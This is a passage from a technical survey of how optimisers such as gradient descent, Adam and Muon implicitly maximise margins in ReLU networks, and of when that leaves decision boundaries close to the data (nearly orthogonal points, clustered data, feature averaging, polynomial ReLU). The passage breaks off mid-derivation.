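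The normalised margin can grow very slowly. Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, for 10,000 epochs. With a constant learning rate, the margin reached about 0.00018. When they raised the learning rate as the loss fell, it reached about 0.0012, with a loss below 10^(−800). Longer training also noticeably improved l2 robustness on both training and test images, consistent with their suggestion.

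### KKT points that are not optima

For a linear classifier, every KKT point is a global optimum. For a ReLU network it may not even be a local one. Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021), in *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, give an example with two training points, (1, 1/4) and (−1, 1/4), both of class +1, and the network

f(x) = v₁ max(0, w₁·x) + v₂ max(0, w₂·x).

Suppose that initially neuron 1 is active on both points, with v₁ > 0, and neuron 2 is inactive on both. An inactive ReLU has zero gradient, so neuron 2 never changes and only neuron 1 can fit the points. As neuron 1's weights grow, neuron 2's fixed weights become negligible, and the direction of the full weight vector approaches that of w₁ = (0, 2), v₁ = 2, with zeros for neuron 2. At this KKT point both output margins are 1 and ‖θ‖² is 8.

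The points lie in nearly opposite directions, so a neuron that fits both can use only their small second coordinate. If each neuron fits one point instead, ‖θ‖² can be as low as 3.88, which is the global optimum. Even small changes to the KKT point can reduce ‖θ‖². Tilting neuron 1 slightly towards the first point lets it be shorter while still giving that point an output of 1. Neuron 2 can then make up the shortfall at the second point, which adds back about half of the reduction in ‖θ‖² from the tilt.

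In this example, missing the optimum also reduces the distance in input space from each point to where the network's output falls to zero. That distance is 0.25 for the network that gradient flow approaches and 1.03 for the optimal network. Neither network's output is ever negative, since both points have the same label. Moving the two points closer to opposite directions makes the gap between the norms arbitrarily large.

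Standard random initialisation produces this bad start with constant probability, which is about 0.6% for these two points, counting the case where the neurons swap roles. In a wide network, some neuron would almost certainly start active on only one point, so this failure looks like an effect of small networks. Other failures do not need an idle neuron. Vardi and colleagues also construct a four-neuron example in which every neuron keeps non-zero weights. Their results for networks without biases vary a good deal with the architecture. In a diagonal network, each hidden neuron receives input from only one neuron or coordinate in the previous layer.

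| Network | Limit of gradient flow in the max-margin problem |
|---|---|
| Fully connected, linear, any depth | Always a global optimum |
| Fully connected, two-layer ReLU | May not be a local optimum |
| Fully connected, two-layer ReLU, every hidden neuron with non-zero input at every training point | Always a local optimum, perhaps not a global one |
| Convolutional, two-layer ReLU, same condition on inputs | May not be a local optimum |
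| Diagonal ReLU with three or more layers, same condition on inputs | May not be a local optimum |

The first premise therefore holds only in a weak sense for ReLU networks. Gradient flow increases the normalised margin and converges to a KKT point, where first-order changes cannot improve the margin further. Reaching a better optimum would not always help. Vardi and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for some datasets, every KKT point has a decision boundary close to the training points.

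### How long the boundary takes to arrive

In the two-neuron network that Smorodinsky and colleagues study, gradient flow does reach the best boundary. They train the hidden weights and biases of

f(x) = max(0, w₁x + b₁) − max(0, w₂x + b₂)

on the points −1 and 1, using the average exponential loss. The max-margin problem has a single KKT point, which is the network given earlier with its boundary at 0. What they wanted to know was how quickly gradient descent gets there.

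Between the two training points there is a region where both neurons are active and f(x) = (w₁ − w₂)x + b₁ − b₂. The boundary is where this equals zero:

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂).

The input margin is 1 − |x*|, so |x*| is the gap to the best possible value.

After some training, each neuron is active on only one training point, neuron 1 on the point 1 and neuron 2 on the point −1. Write p = w₁ + b₁ and q = b₂ − w₂ for the output margins at these points. A step of size η then adds ½ηe^(−p) to both w₁ and b₁. It also adds ½ηe^(−q) to b₂ and subtracts the same amount from w₂. As a result, w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂ never change again, and the numerator of x* is

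b₂ − b₁ = (q − p)/2 + c, where c = (w₁ − b₁ + w₂ + b₂)/2 is constant.

Each step adds ηe^(−p) to p and ηe^(−q) to q. The smaller of the two grows faster, so their difference tends to zero and the numerator tends to c. Both p and q grow like ln(ηt), and so does w₁ − w₂, so the gap |x*| shrinks like |c|/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues prove that the gap is of order 1/ln t for any fixed step size up to 0.5 and almost every starting point where the loss is already below 0.5. The exceptions are starting points with c = 0.

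They present this as a weakness of gradient descent that the theory of gradient flow obscures, but finite steps do not cause it. Gradient flow keeps the same two quantities constant, so its boundary also approaches 0 at the rate 1/ln t, although the theorem about the flow's limit gives no rate.

For example, let w₁ = 2.5 and w₂ = −0.5 at the start, with zero biases and a step size of 0.05, so that c = 1.

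| Steps | Boundary x* | Input margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 1,000 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 1 million | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 1 trillion | 0.04 | 0.96 |

With zero biases, the boundary starts in the best position. Training moves it away within a few hundred steps, then brings it back so slowly that it would need about 10^44 steps to come within 0.01 of that position. The input margin never falls below 0.83, so the slow return leaves only the last part of the margin unrecovered, and the classifier is never fragile.

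Smorodinsky and colleagues also prove an explicit bound. If w₁ starts between 2.7 and 3, w₂ between −0.5 and 0, and the biases at zero, then for step sizes up to 0.3 and all t ≥ 7/η,

x* ≥ 1 / (25 + 5 ln(1 + 4ηt)).

After a million steps of size 0.3, this bound guarantees a gap of only 0.011. The formula for x* gives about 0.09 when the starting point is in the middle of those ranges, so the bound is conservative.

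In simulations, they ran gradient descent 10,000 times from a standard random initialisation. In 2,368 runs the network learned to classify both points correctly. The rest failed because at least one weight started with the wrong sign. Every successful run reached the state in which p and q grow together, most of them within a few hundred thousand steps. In about 10% of the successful runs, |c| was at least 1, as in the example above.

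It is not known whether large networks converge as slowly. Smorodinsky and colleagues consider faster convergence highly improbable, since a large network can contain a pair of neurons like this one. They add that this is hard to prove because the biases in a non-linear network could shift the boundary quickly, even though Lyu and Li showed that the weights of a homogeneous network grow only like (ln t)^(1/k).

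Dividing the step size by the loss removes the bottleneck for linear classifiers, and the gap then shrinks like 1/t. It would do the same in the two-neuron network if the steps were small enough, because p and q would grow in proportion to t. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that in larger networks such steps can overshoot and permanently switch off ReLU neurons.

### Other optimisers maximise other margins

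Gradient descent is steepest descent in the l2 norm. Among all steps of a given l2 length, it takes the one that lowers the loss fastest. Measuring the step in the l-infinity norm instead gives sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, each in the direction that lowers the loss. The l1 norm gives coordinate descent, which moves only the weight with the largest gradient. Gunasekar and co-workers proved in *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) that on linear classifiers each method maximises the output margin relative to the size of w, measured in that method's norm.

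This determines which perturbations the classifier resists best. The lp distance from x to a linear boundary is |w·x| divided by the lq norm of w, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Keeping the l-infinity norm of the weights small therefore maximises the l1 distance, and keeping their l1 norm small maximises the l-infinity distance. A simple example has one point (3, 1) of class +1 and one point (−3, −1) of class −1.

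| Method | Direction of w | l1 distance | l2 distance | l-infinity distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | 3.33 | 3.16 | 2.5 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1) | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Sign descent, which maximises what the literature calls the l-infinity margin, leaves the smallest l-infinity distance of the three.

The architecture can also affect which distance is maximised. A two-layer diagonal linear network multiplies each input coordinate by two weights and adds up the results, so it computes β·x with βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ. The smallest weights that produce a given β have a squared l2 norm equal to twice the l1 norm of β. A global solution of the usual max-margin problem therefore maximises the l-infinity distance for this network, but the l2 distance for a fully connected linear one.

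For non-linear networks, Tsilivis and co-workers (2025) showed that steepest descent in any norm leads a homogeneous network to KKT points of the max-margin problem in that norm. In *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, Gronich and Vardi (2026) extend this result to methods with momentum, which average gradients over recent steps. They assume that the network is smooth in its weights, that the direction of the weights converges to one with a positive margin, and that the learning rate falls faster than t^(1/k − 1).

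One of these methods is Muon, which turns the averaged gradient of each weight matrix into a matrix whose non-zero singular values all equal 1. The practical version approximates this matrix, while an idealised version computes it exactly. In a network, idealised Muon maximises the output margin relative to the largest spectral norm of any layer. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) credits Fan and co-workers with the corresponding result for linear classifiers, which also concerns idealised Muon.

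Muon's margin is more closely tied to the input space than gradient descent's. The product of the layers' spectral norms bounds the Lipschitz constant of a fully connected ReLU network, so the smallest output margin divided by the k-th power of the largest spectral norm is a lower bound on the l2 input margin. This avoids the loss that comes with Frobenius norms. The theorem covers ReLU networks only under an extra condition, which holds if each neuron eventually stops switching between active and inactive on the training points. The condition appeared to fail when Gronich and Vardi trained two-layer ReLU networks on MNIST, but each type of optimiser still reached the largest margin in its own norm, with both ReLU and a smooth activation. They compared margins only in parameter space and list adversarial robustness among the open questions.

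### Adam and the learning-rate schedule

Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for deep networks, divides a running average of each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. If the gradients change slowly, the ratio is close to 1 or −1 and Adam behaves like sign descent. Under the assumptions above, Gronich and Vardi proved that Adam then maximises the l-infinity margin in the KKT sense. Those assumptions require the learning rate to fall faster than it does under many common schedules, including a constant learning rate.

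*Watch Your Step* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) finds a different outcome for such schedules, using a learning rate proportional to t^α. When α is greater than 1/k − 1/2, which includes a constant rate for networks with three or more layers, the gradients shrink faster than Adam's running average of their squares decays, so the average mostly reflects the large gradients of early training. The relative step sizes of the weights become fixed, and Adam continues like gradient descent with a separate learning rate for each weight. It reaches a KKT point for a weighted l2 margin, but the weighting differs from run to run. For deep linear networks, the paper proves that no single squared norm describes the limit of every run.

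In this regime the loss falls exponentially at a rate set by β₂, which controls how quickly Adam discounts past squared gradients. At the common default of 0.999, the loss eventually shrinks by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps, regardless of the learning rate. Between the two regimes, the l-infinity result still holds if the gradient's direction converges to a limit with no zero components.

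Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on three-layer ReLU networks and 1,024 MNIST images. The l-infinity margin was largest when the learning rate fell like t^(−0.7), and small and decreasing when the rate was constant or nearly so. Their theory leaves out a small constant ε that practical versions of Adam add to the denominator. As the gradients vanish, ε eventually dominates the denominator, and Adam should then behave much like gradient descent, which is associated with the l2 margin. With ε at its usual value of 10^(−8), however, the order of the schedules was unchanged when training ended, at a loss of 10^(−10) or after a million steps. Which margin theorem applies to a network therefore depends on how it was trained and for how long.

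### What weight decay changes

Weight decay shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. In gradient descent this is equivalent to adding a penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss, and the weights settle at a finite size. For linear classifiers, the minimiser of the penalised loss approaches the maximum-margin direction as λ goes to zero. Soudry and colleagues note that it generally does not have that direction when λ is fixed. Lyu and Li cite a proof by Wei and co-workers that the limit as λ goes to zero also has the maximum-margin direction for homogeneous networks. This result is stronger than the KKT theorem because the limit is a global optimum, but it holds only if training finds the global minimum of the penalised loss.

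Both effects appear in the two-neuron network. Decay multiplies w₁ − b₁ and w₂ + b₂, which otherwise stay constant, by 1 − ηλ at each step, so the numerator of x* falls to zero exponentially. With λ = 0.001 and the starting point of the earlier table, the boundary comes within 0.01 of its best position after about 60,000 steps, compared with 10^44 without decay. But it ends at exactly 0 only because the data are symmetric. If the training set contains the point 1 twice, the boundary settles at about −0.06. Without decay it would still tend to 0, though very slowly.

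AdamW, a version of Adam, applies weight decay separately from the gradient step. Xie and Li proved that, for smooth models, its limit points satisfy the KKT conditions for a different problem, minimising the loss subject to a bound on the largest weight. In *Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow*, Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz (2026) compare AdamW-style decay with an ordinary penalty on diagonal linear networks. With an ordinary penalty, two layers are enough to penalise the l1 norm of β, which favours classifiers that use few input coordinates and, for a given output margin, increases the l-infinity distance to the boundary. They find that with AdamW-style decay and sign descent, the network needs more layers to favour such classifiers.

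## Data on which margin maximisation leaves the boundary close

The second premise, that a large normalised margin implies a large input margin at the training points, fails on some datasets. On these, even the largest possible normalised margin guarantees only a small distance between the training points and the boundary, while networks with far smaller normalised margins have boundaries much farther away. The clearest case is the nearly orthogonal points that Vardi and colleagues studied in 2022.

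### Nearly orthogonal training points

The training set consists of m points in d dimensions, each of length √d, so a point's coordinates have a typical size of about 1. The inner product of any two points is at most a·d in absolute value, for some constant a below 1. Random points in many dimensions meet this condition easily, since their inner products are typically about √d. Two orthogonal points are √(2d) apart, so a boundary could lie about 0.7√d from both.

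A network with one hidden neuron per training point comes within a constant factor of this distance. Neuron j has output weight yⱼ, the label of point xⱼ, and

wⱼ = 2xⱼ / ((1 − a)d), bⱼ = −(1 + a)/(1 − a).

The neuron's input is 2/(1 − a) − (1 + a)/(1 − a) = 1 at its own point and at most 2a/(1 − a) − (1 + a)/(1 − a) = −1 at any other training point, so its own point is the only training point where it is active. Since wⱼ has length 2/((1 − a)√d), moving any training point x by up to (1 − a)√d/4 changes every neuron's input by at most 1/2. The point's own neuron therefore stays active, all the others stay inactive, and the output keeps its sign.

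Gradient flow does not find this network. Let c be the smaller class's share of the training points, and let p be the largest absolute inner product between two different points. Vardi and colleagues assume that

m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

For every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point of the max-margin problem, there is provably a single vector z that can change the predicted class of every training point. Subtracting z from any point of class +1 takes the output from 1 to −1 or below, and adding z to any point of class −1 does the reverse. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If the classes are balanced and m grows with d, z is much shorter than √d.

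The theorem covers every KKT point, so it holds for any network width and any starting weights, as long as gradient flow fits the data. The vector z is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, so it depends on the training data but hardly on the network. Vardi and colleagues point out that real image classifiers behave similarly. Some "universal" perturbations fool a classifier on many images, and some perturbations transfer from one classifier to another.

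### Why one vector flips every point

For neuron j, the KKT equation of the previous section becomes

wⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ and bⱼ = vⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ.

Here sᵢⱼ is 1 if the neuron is active at xᵢ, 0 if it is inactive, and any number from 0 to 1 if its input there is zero.

The robust network does not satisfy these equations. Its weight vector wⱼ is a positive multiple of xⱼ alone, with coefficient 2/((1 − a)d). At a KKT point the bias would have to equal this coefficient, which is small and positive, but the robust network's bias must be −1 or lower.

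To see where z comes from, let u = Σ yᵢxᵢ and move a point of class +1 by −ηu for some small η > 0. The limit on m prevents the inner products between different points from outweighing those of the points with themselves, so wⱼ·u has the same sign as vⱼ. The move therefore lowers the input of every neuron with a positive output weight and raises the input of every neuron with a negative one, and neither change can raise the network's output.

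The neurons with negative output weights must together produce an output of −1 at each of at least cm points, and each of those points contributes a component to their weights. When the input moves along −u, the effects of these components add up, so the output falls by roughly cm·η. Some of these neurons may be inactive at first, but the KKT equations limit how far below zero their inputs can be, and a short initial step activates them. For the output to fall by 2, η must be about 2/(cm). Since u has length about √(md), z has length about 2√(d/(c²m)).

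### A worked example

Suppose that the m points are exactly orthogonal, with half in each class. Let u₊ be the sum of the points of class +1 and u₋ the sum of the points of class −1, and take a network with two neurons and no biases:

f(x) = v max(0, w₊·x) − v max(0, w₋·x), where w₊ = λv u₊ and w₋ = λv u₋.

At a point of class +1, the first neuron's input is λvd and the second's is zero. The KKT equation for the hidden weights holds if every point has multiplier λ. The equation for the output weight is v = (m/2)·λ·λvd, which gives λ = √(2/(md)). The output margin is λv²d, which equals 1 if v² = √(m/(2d)). With these values the network is a KKT point.

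Each hidden weight vector has length v, so ‖θ‖² = 4v² and the guarantee from the weight norm is

2/‖θ‖² = √(d/(2m)).

The true distance is only slightly larger. At a point of class +1, (u₊ − u₋)·x equals d, and the nearest part of the boundary is where this quantity reaches zero. Since u₊ − u₋ has length √(md), the input margin is

d/√(md) = √(d/m).

For m = 2, this is half the distance between the two points, the largest distance any boundary could achieve. The distance shrinks as the number of points grows. With d = 10,000 and m = 2,500, the guarantee is 1.4 and the input margin is 2, although points of opposite classes are 141 apart. If each training point lies on its own coordinate axis, changing 2,500 coordinates by slightly more than 0.04 each can flip any prediction.

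This network is already the global optimum of the max-margin problem among networks without biases, so a better solution of that problem would not help. The outputs over the m/2 points of class +1 must sum to at least m/2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each neuron contributes at most |vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖√(md/2) to this sum, so Σ|vⱼ|‖wⱼ‖ ≥ √(m/(2d)) over the neurons with positive output weights. The same bound holds for the other class, with the neurons whose output weights are negative. Therefore ‖θ‖² is at least 4√(m/(2d)), which the two-neuron network attains.

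The network with one neuron per point is far more robust on these data. Here a = 0, so the general theorem guarantees that it withstands perturbations of √d/4, or 25. Vardi and colleagues note that for orthogonal points the actual distance to the boundary is √d/2, or 50.

Its biases are responsible for almost all of this. Without them, and with weights wⱼ = xⱼ/d, the network still gives every training point an output margin of 1. But at xᵢ all the other neurons now have an input of exactly zero, where before it was −1, and the slightest movement towards their points activates them. The output then responds with slope 1/√d to xᵢ's own coordinate and to each of the m/2 coordinates of the opposite class. The combined slope is √((1 + m/2)/d), so the boundary is at distance

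√(2d/(m + 2)),

or about 2.8. The shortest such perturbation changes 1,251 coordinates by 0.08 each. The table gives the sum of squared weights after balancing each neuron's output weight against its other weights.

| Network | Sum of squared weights | Guaranteed distance | Input margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neurons, no biases | 1.41 | 1.41 | 2 |
| One neuron per point, no biases | 50 | 0.04 | 2.83 |
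| One neuron per point, with biases | 5,001 | 0.0004 | 50 |

The network with the largest normalised margin has the smallest input margin. The most robust network has by far the smallest normalised margin, and nearly all of its weight norm comes from its biases, which the max-margin problem penalises like any other weight.

The KKT equations imply that a bias-free network on these data has a slope of at most √(m/d), so its input margin is at least 2. They also imply that the perturbation of length 2.83 brings the output of every such network to zero, so the margin is at most 2.83. Gradient flow on a bias-free network therefore always ends with an input margin between 2 and 2.83. The two networks without biases are both KKT points, and their margins are the two ends of this range.

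Training the biases as well does not lead to the robust network. The two-neuron KKT network then has small positive biases, and its input margin is again exactly √(d/m). The general theorem covers other KKT networks with biases, since 2,500 points is below its limit of 3,333. The constant in its final bound is too large to be useful here, because it allows z to have length 102, while the midpoint between two opposite points is only 71 away. But the vector constructed in the proof has length 9.5 for these data, and a vector of length 5 in the same direction already brings the output to zero. Every two-layer ReLU network that gradient flow can converge to therefore has an input margin of at most about 5, a tenth of the robust network's.

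### Datasets beyond the theorem's limit

The theorem allows m to be up to about a third of d when the points are orthogonal, but the limit is much smaller when they are random. In 10,000 dimensions, the inner product of two random points of length 100 has a standard deviation of 100. The largest inner product among a dozen such points is typically about 250, which limits m to about 13.

Vardi and colleagues also give a version for datasets of any size. It requires the limit to hold only for the points whose output margin is exactly 1, and shows only that z flips those points. The other points may form clusters or have different lengths. However, it is hard to tell before training how many points will end up with the minimum output margin.

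Their experiments suggest that the limit comes from the proof. They trained two-layer networks on random points in d dimensions, with d from 100 to 1,000 and between d^0.5 and d^1.5 points (up to about 31,600). They kept raising the learning rate and trained until the loss was below 10^(−30). They then perturbed the points along Σ yᵢxᵢ, summed over the points whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest. At least 92% of the training points were in this group, even in the largest datasets. A perturbation much smaller than √d along this single direction flipped the classification of all of them. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 neurons, with as many points as dimensions, made almost no difference.

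The labels in these experiments were random, so the networks could learn nothing that applied to new inputs. Both the theorem and the experiments concern training points only. A network that has only memorised random labels might be expected to have a boundary close to its data, so the next question was whether networks that generalise well have the same weakness.

### Clustered data and new inputs

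Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) answered this question in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* by replacing the individual points with clusters. Their data come from k Gaussian clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly orthogonal. All points in a cluster have the same label. The noise has standard deviation σ ≤ 1 in each coordinate, so when σ = 1 a typical point is about as far from its centre as the centre is from the origin.

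They prove that, given at least k(ln d)² training points, every two-layer ReLU network at a KKT point classifies almost all new inputs correctly with high probability over the training set, even if it has many more parameters than training points. But adding or subtracting one fixed vector, depending on the input's label, changes the same network's prediction on almost all new inputs. This vector is a multiple of the sum of the cluster centres, each multiplied by its label. Its length is at most a constant times √(d/(c²k)), where c is now the smaller class's share of the clusters.

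A robust network exists here too. It has one neuron per cluster, and the neuron for the cluster centred at μⱼ has weights 4μⱼ/d and bias −2. With high probability, this network classifies a new input correctly and withstands perturbations up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, with σ = 1/√d, a nearest-neighbour classifier also generalises well, and changing its prediction takes a perturbation of order √d.

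Frei and colleagues explain the fragility by comparing the trained network with the linear classifier (1/d) Σⱼ yⱼμⱼ·x, where yⱼ is the label of cluster j. This classifier separates the two classes with high probability. Its output on a typical input is of order 1, but its slope is about √(k/d) because it responds to movement along all k centres. A perturbation of order √(d/k) can therefore change its prediction. The proof shows that the KKT networks, though nonlinear, are also sensitive to all k directions at once. The robust network, by contrast, responds near each input only to movement along one centre.

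The theorem separates the trained network from the best one only when the number of clusters, k, is large. If k is small, √(d/k) is not much less than √d.

At the same time, the number of clusters cannot be too large for the dimension. The precise assumption is

k(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1)/10,

where p is the largest absolute inner product between two centres. For ten clusters with orthogonal centres, this requires about 3,400 dimensions if σ = 1/√d, which is close to the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image. If σ = 1, it requires about 51 million dimensions. The assumption is sufficient for the proof and may not be necessary, but it means that the theorem itself covers only very well separated clusters at ordinary image sizes.

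### Neurons that average over their class

The theorems about KKT points give little detail about the individual neurons. In the worked example, gradient flow could in principle end with two neurons that each combine a whole class, or with one neuron per point. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, conjectured which of these happens on clustered data. If training starts from very small random weights, they expected a ReLU network to approach a multiple of

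F(x) = max(0, Σ₊ μⱼ·x) − max(0, Σ₋ μⱼ·x),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the clusters of class +1 and class −1. This is the two-neuron network of the worked example, with cluster centres in place of training points.

For orthogonal centres of length 1 and little noise, they proved that F withstands perturbations slightly shorter than 1/√k and fails for some slightly longer ones. If the centres have length √d, the threshold becomes √(d/k), which agrees with the √(d/m) of the example. They conjectured that training leads to F and supported this with experiments, but did not prove it.

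In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved the conjecture in a closely related setting. They call each cluster centre a feature, and use "feature averaging" to mean that a neuron's weight vector points towards the average of the centres in its class. Their data have exactly orthogonal centres of length √d and noise with σ = 1. They train the hidden layer by gradient descent with finite steps and keep the output weights fixed, positive for half the neurons and negative for the rest.

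The theorem applies from a number of steps of order 1/η, where η is the step size, up to a number that grows roughly like e^(√k). Throughout this period the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly, and every neuron's weight vector is close to the same multiple of

Σⱼ μⱼ/‖μⱼ‖², summed over the clusters of its class.

The biases stay close to zero. A perturbation of order √(d/k) then changes the prediction on almost every new input, although a network with one neuron per cluster withstands perturbations up to √d/3.

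Two features of gradient descent produce the averaging. Among the points on which it is active, a neuron with a positive output weight moves towards those of class +1 and away from those of class −1. Because the noise is as large as the centres, the neuron starts out active on some points of every cluster, so the early updates pull it towards all the class +1 centres together, and it becomes active on all of those clusters. The logistic loss then keeps the clusters' contributions in balance. If one cluster has a smaller output margin than the others, its points have larger gradients, and the neurons move further in its direction until the margins are similar again.

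The proof requires d to be at least of order k^10, which is ten billion for ten clusters, and the number of training points to be at least of order k^7. It also requires very small initial weights and a step size of order d^(−2) or less. In simulations, however, averaging appeared with ten clusters in 3,072 dimensions, 1,000 training points, a step size of 0.001 and only 100 steps. It persisted with 50,000 training points, and also when the centres were slightly correlated or differed in length. It broke down with larger step sizes or larger initial weights, so limits on both seem necessary.

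Li and colleagues also looked for averaging in image classifiers. They took a ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, already trained on CIFAR-10 and replaced its last layer with a two-layer ReLU network. They then trained only the new layers to separate the first five classes from the other five. They used the mean internal representation of each class as its feature and found that each neuron was about equally aligned with all five features on its own side. In a similar test on image representations from CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, the neurons again mixed the features.

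These tests support the claim about how a final classifier combines features that are already well separated. They are weaker evidence about the input margin, because the clusters are in the network's internal representation, while the relevant perturbations are made to the image. The ResNet18 had also been trained on CIFAR-10 before the test, and that training partly produced the clusters.

To test robustness, the researchers trained ResNet18 networks from scratch on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Some networks learned only two labels, odd or even for MNIST and two groups of five classes for CIFAR-10. Others learned all ten labels, and the researchers then combined their outputs into the same two-way decision. Under attacks of increasing size, the networks trained on ten labels kept a higher accuracy in both the l2 and the l-infinity norm. One would expect this if two-label training makes a network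 average features that ten labels would keep separate. But finer labels also give a network more information about each image, which could improve robustness in other ways, so the comparison does not show that averaging is the cause. With ten classes, the theory also predicts that the two kinds of network differ by a factor of only about √10, or 3.2.

The boundary can be close to the data even without averaging within each neuron. In the worked example, the bias-free network with one neuron per point does no averaging, yet its input margin is only 2.83, compared with 2 for the network that averages completely. Small contributions from many neurons add up in the output just as they do inside a single neuron. The robust network avoids this because its biases keep the neurons of other points switched off. Larger initial weights might therefore prevent the averaging that Li and colleagues describe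 without making the network robust, since the theorems about KKT points hold for any initial weights from which training fits the data.

### What the later work removed

Each of the three papers relies on restrictive conditions, and the later ones remove some of those in the first.

| | Vardi and colleagues | Frei and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Nearly orthogonal points | Clusters with nearly orthogonal centres | Clusters with exactly orthogonal centres |
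| Size of training set | At most about d/3 | May greatly exceed d | May greatly exceed d |
| Inputs that the perturbation flips | All training points | Almost all new inputs | Almost all new inputs |
| Stage of training | Limit of infinite time | Limit of infinite time | After finitely many steps |
| Starting weights | Any from which training fits the data | Any from which training fits the data | Very small and random |
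| Trained layers | Two | Two | First of two |

Frei and colleagues showed that the original result does not depend on having fewer training points than dimensions, a condition under which a network can fit any labels. They also proved the conclusion for new inputs rather than training points. Their theorem includes the earlier one as a special case, because clusters without noise are single points.

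The orthogonality assumption remains, but it now applies to the cluster centres. This is a substantial restriction because it makes the two classes linearly separable, and in many real classification problems they are not. Frei and colleagues conjecture that the result also holds for many more clusters, where no linear classifier would work. Some condition on the data is certainly necessary, because in the one-dimensional example with two training points, and for two orthogonal points in any number of dimensions, solving the max-margin problem puts the boundary in the best possible place.

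The objection about infinite time is serious because convergence can be very slow, as in the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, so a network in practical use could still be far from the limit that the theorems describe. In the setting of Li and colleagues, slow convergence to a fragile network does not keep the boundary far from the data at any time that their theorem covers. The network is already fragile after on the order of 1/η steps, long before it could come close to a KKT point. Their theorem assumes small starting weights and fixed output weights.

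None of the three papers proves a corresponding theorem for trained networks with more than two layers. Vardi and colleagues list deeper ReLU networks as an open question, and Li and colleagues' only evidence on them is the ResNet18 experiments. Depth could make a trained network more or less robust, because a deeper network can represent thresholds in more ways than through the biases of a single hidden layer, and its max-margin problem penalises the weights differently. The theorems also assume ordinary ReLU neurons and training on two labels. With a different activation function or finer labels, gradient descent can reach a robust network on the same clustered data.

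## Data on which ordinary training provably keeps the boundary far

Changing the activation function or using finer labels can keep a trained network's boundary far from the clustered data of the previous section. With either change, training without adversarial examples provably reaches a robust radius within a constant factor of the best possible.

### The largest distance any classifier can achieve

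The data come from K equally likely Gaussian clusters in D dimensions. The centres μ₁, …, μ_K have length 1 and are orthogonal to each other. The noise has variance α²/D in each coordinate, so a typical input lies about α from its centre. K₁ clusters have label +1 and the other K₂ have label −1. The centres in the previous section had length √d, so a distance of √(d/k) there corresponds to 1/√K here.

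Two centres are √2 apart. Min and Vidal proved in 2025 that perturbations of half that length, √2/2 or about 0.71, can make any classifier misclassify at least a fraction min(K₁, K₂)/K of inputs, which is half of them when the classes are equally large.

To see why, suppose the same noise vector ε is added to every centre. For a centre μₖ of class +1 and a centre μₗ of class −1, the midpoint (μₖ + μₗ)/2 + ε is exactly √2/2 from both noisy inputs, so any prediction there is wrong for one of them. These midpoints form a grid with a row for each of the K₁ centres of class +1 and a column for each of the K₂ centres of class −1. If every row has a midpoint that the classifier does not assign to +1, an attack can succeed on all K₁ inputs of class +1. Otherwise, the classifier assigns +1 to every midpoint in some row. That row crosses every column, so an attack can succeed on all K₂ inputs of class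 −1.

This limit applies to new inputs. Because of the noise, training points from different clusters are typically √(2 + 2α²) apart, so a boundary fitted only to the training points could stay more than √2/2 from all of them.

Assigning x to the class of the nearest centre, the one with the largest inner product with x, nearly reaches the limit. For an input from cluster k, this rule is correct as long as x·(μₖ − μₗ) is positive for every centre μₗ of the other class. Each of these inner products equals 1 plus noise of standard deviation α√(2/D), and a perturbation of length r changes it by at most r√2. The distance to the boundary is therefore about √2/2, with an error of order α/√D for each opposing centre.

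The most accurate classifier possible for these data, the Bayes classifier, predicts the sign of

Σ₊ exp(D μₖ·x/α²) − Σ₋ exp(D μₖ·x/α²),

where Σ₊ and Σ₋ run over the clusters of each class. The largest exponent dominates, so this is almost the nearest-centre rule. Min and Vidal proved that, for any ν from a small minimum up to √2, it withstands perturbations of length (√2 − ν)/2 with probability at least

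1 − 2K exp(−Dν²/(64α²)).

With 20 clusters in 2,000 dimensions and α = 1, this guarantees a radius of 0.46 for 98% of inputs. With α = 0.1, it guarantees a radius of 0.66 for all but about one input in a trillion. A classifier can be both accurate and robust on these data.

### Polynomial ReLU

In 2024, Min and Vidal proposed replacing ReLU with a polynomial version, pReLU, in which a neuron with weights w outputs

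max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

With p = 1 this is an ordinary ReLU neuron. For an input of length 1 at an angle θ below 90° from w, the output is ‖w‖cos^p θ. A larger p doesn't change the output for an input in the direction of w, but reduces it at every other angle below 90°. At 60°, the output is ‖w‖/2 for p = 1 and ‖w‖/8 for p = 3. Dividing by ‖w‖^(p−1) keeps a two-layer network homogeneous of order 2.

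The 2024 paper compares two classifiers that such networks can represent. The first is the network F of the previous section, whose two neurons point at the class averages. The second has a neuron for each centre:

F_p(x) = Σ₊ max(0, μₖ·x)^p − Σ₋ max(0, μₖ·x)^p.

When p is at least 2 and the noise is low, F_p withstands almost everything up to √2/2, compared with 1/√K for F.

A calculation at a centre of class +1, where F_p equals 1, shows why p matters. Suppose a perturbation lowers the input's component along its own centre to 1 − a and raises its components along the opposing centres to b₁, b₂ and so on. It reaches the boundary when

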